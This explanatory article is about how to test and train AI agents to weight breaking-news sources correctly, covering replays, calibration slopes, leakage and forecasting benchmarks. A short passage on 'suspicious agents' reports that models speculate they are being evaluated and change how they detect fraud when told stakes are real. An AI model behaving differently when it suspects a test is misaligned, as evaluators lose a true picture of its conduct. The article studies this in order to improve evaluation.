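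The training data should include sources whose records range from nearly perfect to no better than chance. Some sources should become more or less reliable partway through, sometimes with an announced cause, such as a change of owner, and sometimes without one. The data should also include cases where every source is wrong, which Zhou and colleagues recommend for reducing conformity, and cases where the best response is to wait.

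True scoops from weak sources need particular care because they are rare. In the tariff example, the weaker account reported 12 true claims and 294 false ones. If a developer balances the training set by keeping all 12 true reports but only 12 of the false ones, the Brier score trains the model to predict a 50% chance that a report from the account is true, when the correct figure is about 4%. Giving each remaining false report 24.5 times the weight of a true one restores the correct probability.

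A model can recognise some of these scoops, for example because the account posted an original photograph. But a reward for correct answers can't reinforce believing such posts until the model tries believing one. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle, models had an even chance of learning a rare action when about 35 groups of attempts were expected to include a success with it. If 4% of the questions involve such scoops, and the model believes them in 1 of every 100 attempts, then with eight attempts per question it would need about 11,000 questions to expect 35 such groups, whereas Afifi and colleagues' training run had about 2,100.

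That threshold comes from a game and varied with the training settings, so it may not apply to news. A scoring rule should make the problem easier, because a forecast of 6% scores better than one of 2% when the scoop proves true. The model can then learn in small steps without first having to label an unlikely report true.

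## How can one test whether an agent discounts early reports correctly?

To test how an agent weights sources, one has to question it before the truth is known. In their track-record experiment, Zhang and colleagues also asked each model about cases where a trusted record settled the dispute. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both answered all of these correctly, although swapping the sources' histories had changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 points but had not changed Qwen's. A test that checked only those answers would give both models the same score.

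### Replaying a story as it broke

The most realistic test releases the reports on a real event one at a time, in their original order and wording. The false tariff headline of April 2025 shows what each step can measure:

| Time | Report released to the agent | What the step tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital's post | How much weight a little-known account gets |
| 10:13 | The same words from Walter Bloomberg | Whether a copy counts as new evidence |
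| 10:14 | ForexLive's warning about the unclear source | Whether confidence falls |
| 10:15 | CNBC reads out the headline | Whether a strong outlet gets full weight for repeating a claim |
| 10:19 | Reuters' alert citing CNBC | Whether the agent uses the citation |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports the White House denial | Whether the agent revises its belief |

After each report, the agent gives a probability that Hassett said Trump was considering a pause, and chooses to buy, sell, hold or check further. The testers score the probability against the later finding that Hassett didn't say it.

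One outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, since a 30% forecast can be right even if the event happens. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared models' forecasts with those of a human crowd at the same moment. But such a crowd rarely exists in the first minutes of a story, and crowds can be wrong, as were the traders who pushed up share prices on 7 April. Testers can instead average an agent's scores over many events, or invent sources with known error rates and calculate the right probability after each report.

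Coverage of the tariff headline is probably in a current model's training data, so a fair replay needs events from after the model's release. Someone has to save the reports on those events as they appear. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) does this for prediction-market questions. Its system queries four search services every two days while a question is open, stores every result with its source and retrieval time, and replays the stored results once the outcome is known. If a collection runs late, the system marks it as missed instead of reconstructing it. Breaking news would need much faster collection, since the tariff story went from first post to official denial in 22 minutes.

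One can also give the agent all the reports at once in a separate run. If its final probability is better that way, it has trouble revising its earlier beliefs. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) replayed three months of news day by day. GPT-5.5 got 24.8% of questions right when it updated its forecasts as the news arrived, and 31.2% when it answered each question afresh one day before it resolved. Some of the difference may come from considering one question at a time. In another test, five agents started with the weakest agent's forecasts, and none improved them enough to match the score for making no forecast.

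Testers shouldn't ask whether a report has been corrected, because asking prompts the agent to check. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested agents on people who had recently died. When asked directly, the agents nearly always found out about the death. When the agents were asked to recommend people for a future project, their accuracy was typically 27.5 points lower, even at high reasoning effort, because they often recommended someone who had died.

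Testing an agent by replay means assuming that its actions wouldn't have changed what happened next. This is reasonable for a small trade, but not for a security agent that disconnects a server, because disconnecting it would change the later log entries. Such an agent needs a simulated network that responds to its actions.

### What to change between runs

A single replay can't show why an agent doubted a report. The agent may have relied on the source's record, reacted to the wording or guessed that the story was a hoax. To find out, the testers run the replay again with one feature changed.

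Testers can swap two sources' track records and keep everything else the same. This works best with invented names, because a model already associates real outlets such as Reuters with some level of reliability. Testers should record the model's probabilities as well as its choices. When Zhang and colleagues varied whether the reports were independent, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by less than one point. The model may have ignored independence, or given it some weight but not enough to override the sources' histories. Its probabilities could distinguish between these explanations.

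Testers can vary the report's age by presenting the same report as published two minutes or two hours after the event, and giving the agent the source's track record at each age. If an outlet's likelihood ratio is 10 at two minutes and 90 at two hours, the report should shift the agent's log-odds by 2.3 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. Testers should also shuffle the order of the reports in the prompt while keeping their timestamps. Otherwise, an agent that favors whichever report comes last may appear to be discounting early ones correctly. In Zhang and colleagues' test, event times changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 52 points, and the order of the text changed them by 44.

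To test whether an agent accounts for independence, testers replace an independent second report with a copy of the first. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 10, two independent reports should shift the log-odds by 4.6, while a report and an automatic copy of it should shift them by 2.3. Testers should reword some of the copies, since identical text is easy to spot.

The test must include true early reports from sources with poor track records and false ones from sources with good track records. Otherwise, an agent could score well by believing every famous outlet and nobody else. As in training data, these cases must be as rare as the track records imply, or count for less in the overall score, so that the test doesn't penalise an agent for using the record correctly.

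### Measuring the slope

The swap shows whether a track record matters to the agent. To find out whether it matters by the right amount, the testers can give the agent four-option questions and state the source's accuracy. For accuracies of 25%, 40%, 70% and 90%, the formula given earlier puts the correct log-odds shifts at 0, 0.69, 1.95 and 3.30. The testers plot the agent's average shift against the correct one and fit a straight line:

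agent's shift = intercept + slope × correct shift

A slope of 1 through zero is correct. The table shows three ways an agent can go wrong.

| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Ignores reliability | Reacts half as much as it should | Trusts every source too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.69 | 1.50 | 0.35 | 1.69 |
| 70% | 1.95 | 1.50 | 0.97 | 2.95 |
| 90% | 3.30 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 4.30 |
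| **Slope** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Intercept** | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

A positive intercept means the agent trusts a source that is no better than chance, which it should not do. A slope between 0 and 1 means the agent responds too weakly to differences in reliability, and a slope above 1 means it responds too strongly.

Guo and colleagues tested two small models with sources whose stated accuracy ranged from 5% to 95%. Applied to their results, the measure gives a slope of about 0.07 and an intercept of 1.6 for Gemma 4 E2B, and a slope of about 0.26 and an intercept of 2.8 for Qwen 3.5 2B. Gemma therefore hardly distinguishes between sources. Qwen distinguishes a little better, but it multiplies the odds by 16 after a report from a source at chance level.

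A model is easier to sway on some questions than on others, so the testers should use the same questions at every stated accuracy. With 50 questions at each of the four accuracies, and shifts that typically fall 1.5 from the line, the slope has a standard error of about 0.08, which is small enough to tell a slope of 0.7 from one of 1. Answers of 0% or 100% give infinite shifts, so the testers also need a rule for handling them. They could count these answers as 0.5% and 99.5%, and report how often they occur.

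The same plot works for news and alarms if the likelihood ratio comes from the source's hit and false-alarm rates. For the two accounts that posted the tariff headline in the opening example, the correct shifts are 3.40 and 0.69.

### Scoring beliefs and actions separately

An agent can state the right probability and still choose the wrong action. In the earlier example, acting on a report that is 50% likely to be true is worth 20 and waiting is worth 35. An agent that says 50% and then acts gets the best possible expected Brier score but does 15 worse than if it had waited. Another agent might say 30%, which is wrong, and still choose the best action by waiting.

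Testers should score the agent's probability by itself, then compare its action with the best action given that probability. The two results show whether to fix the agent's judgement of sources or the rule it uses to act. In *ForecastGym*, Gemini 3.8 Flash's probabilities improved when it could see the market's prices, but its trades still made no significant profit.

A score for actions also needs to count missed opportunities. Suppose filter A blocks 95% of false reports and 60% of true ones, while filter B blocks 80% of false reports and 5% of true ones. If 40% of reports are true, and acting gains 100 on a true report and loses 60 on a false one, acting on the reports that pass yields a net gain of 1,420 per 100 incoming reports with A and 3,080 with B. A would look better if its developers published only the share of false reports it blocks, but it yields more than B only when fewer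 than about 14% of reports are true.

Developers often leave measuring a defence's false alarms until last. *Browser Immune System (BIS)* (2026) describes a browser extension that runs seven checks on a page to detect threats. When its developers tried it on eleven public pages, two of the checks raised alarms on ordinary pages. They say they still have to measure its false alarms on popular websites. Such measurements require many harmless cases. To show with 95% confidence that a filter blocks fewer than 1% of true reports, a developer must test it on about 300 true reports and find that it blocks none.

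### When the answer leaks into the test

An agent can appear to judge sources well because its training data included how the story ended. Telling the model to ignore later knowledge doesn't work, because models can't reliably tell when they learned something, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) notes.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort the score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as a shift from the leak-free forecast towards the outcome. Shifting the forecast a fraction w of the way removes a fraction w(2 − w) of its Brier penalty. For example, if the leak-free forecast is 30% and the event happens, the penalty is 0.49. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome raises it to 65% and cuts the penalty to 0.12, a 75% reduction.

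In this model, leakage helps the agent most when the outcome was surprising and well covered in the training data, as with famous hoaxes from trusted sources and correct scoops from obscure accounts. Leakage therefore makes the test least reliable on the cases that are most useful for testing source weighting.

A common check for leakage, where a model has already seen the outcomes in training, compares its scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie compared five leading models' scores on older and newer questions, all of which resolved after the models' cutoffs. Four models still did significantly better on the older questions, because training data is legitimately more informative about the period just after the cutoff than about later months. A sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff is better evidence of leakage. Testers can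 also compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before any of the events.

Published training cutoffs aren't fully reliable either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided nobody later adds recent facts to its system prompt.

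Searching the web for old reports also leaks outcomes. Tao and colleagues reran their searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, using each service's date filter to exclude later pages. The results all but stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the service. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 with the worst service's results, compared with 0.224 with results saved from another service before the event. Many pages have no date, and others keep their original date after an update, such as a match preview that later becomes a report of the score.

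Search engines also rank old pages by what people consider important now. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. A search for old reports about a company could similarly rank the one account that turned out to be right above the others.

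Archives only partly solve the problem. Goel and colleagues used Common Crawl News, which keeps dated copies of articles that stay the same when outlets edit the originals. But it doesn't include social media, where many stories break, and a saved copy may not be the first version of an article. If the archive holds only a corrected version, the replay should leave it out, because the corrected text would hide the outlet's original error.

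The choice of questions can give away answers too. Paleka and colleagues found a question in an existing test about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would ask that unless it had happened. Testers should therefore select claims when they first appear, and keep the rumours that are never settled to test whether the agent can wait.

### Suspicious agents and small samples

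Agents may behave differently if they suspect a test. In *ScamWorld* (2026), which tests agents on reconstructed fraudulent websites, in 70% of its attempts Gemini 3.8 Flash speculated that it was being evaluated. When three other models were told that their payments were real, they detected the fraud in 77 attempts where it had previously deceived them, but were deceived in 61 attempts where they had previously detected it.

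An agent that expects a trick may distrust every report. Testers can make this less likely by including many ordinary true stories, and they can check whether the results differ when the agent mentions being tested. General suspicion should affect the intercept more than the slope, because it lowers trust in good and bad sources alike. Suspicion only of sources that look too reliable could still change the slope.

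The number of separate events limits what a replay can show. Twenty reports on one hoax share one outcome, so they are closer to one test case than to twenty. An agent can also do well by luck if many questions depend on the same event. Tao and colleagues therefore allow at most one question per event and calculate uncertainty by question instead of by forecast. With 144 scored questions, they couldn't reliably distinguish three of their four main models.

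If the difference between two agents' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across events, detecting an average difference of 0.03 four times out of five would take about 350 events. Invented cases are much easier to produce than real replays, so it makes sense to measure the slope on invented cases and use the replays to check that the agent behaves similarly on actual news.

### What live forecasting benchmarks reveal

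Live benchmarks avoid most leakage by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Their weakness is that they rarely vary the sources.

ForecastBench tests people and AI systems on forecasting questions drawn from data series and prediction markets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation.

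ForecastBench's most useful feature for testing source weighting is that many of its prompts include a market price, a source with a good track record. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by repeating that price. On the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9, so the models were right to use it but would have done better by copying it exactly. They may have given the price too little weight, or moved away from it on the wrong questions.

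Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 did no better than repeating the price in the prompt. The article's headline figure is that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market, but this comparison is harsher than it sounds because the market price used was ten days newer than the one the forecasters had been shown.

FutureX lets agents search the live web. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that developers then have to wait days or weeks for results. A low score also doesn't show whether the agent missed a good source or read it and gave it too little weight.

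Prophet Arena gives every model the same news summaries and market prices. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) score the models' forecasts for accuracy, calibration and market returns. They found that models sometimes misunderstood their sources and combined new information more slowly than markets did as an event approached. But giving every model the same sources doesn't show how a forecast would change if one source had a worse record.

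ForecastGym replays the same questions with different search services. Changing the service moved Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four main models differed by only 0.027. After being told the outcomes, Gemini 3.8 Flash also diagnosed the cases where the models, including itself, trailed the market most. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missed public information as to misreading. Weighting may still matter, because the models slightly beat the market when the evidence pointed to the right outcome and fell behind only when it was mixed or misleading. The replay merges near-identical articles, so it can't test whether an agent would avoid double counting them by itself.

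Some benchmarks remove the problem of early reports. *LEAF* (2026), for example, discards unverified information before the model sees it. This suits a test of forecasting from established facts, but it leaves out the first minutes of a breaking story.

Prophet Arena would be the easiest of these to adapt, since it already stores each item's web address and timestamp. Its developers could add each source's checked record to half of the runs. If the forecasts in those runs were no better than in the others, the models either weren't using the records or were using them badly, and the slope test could show which.
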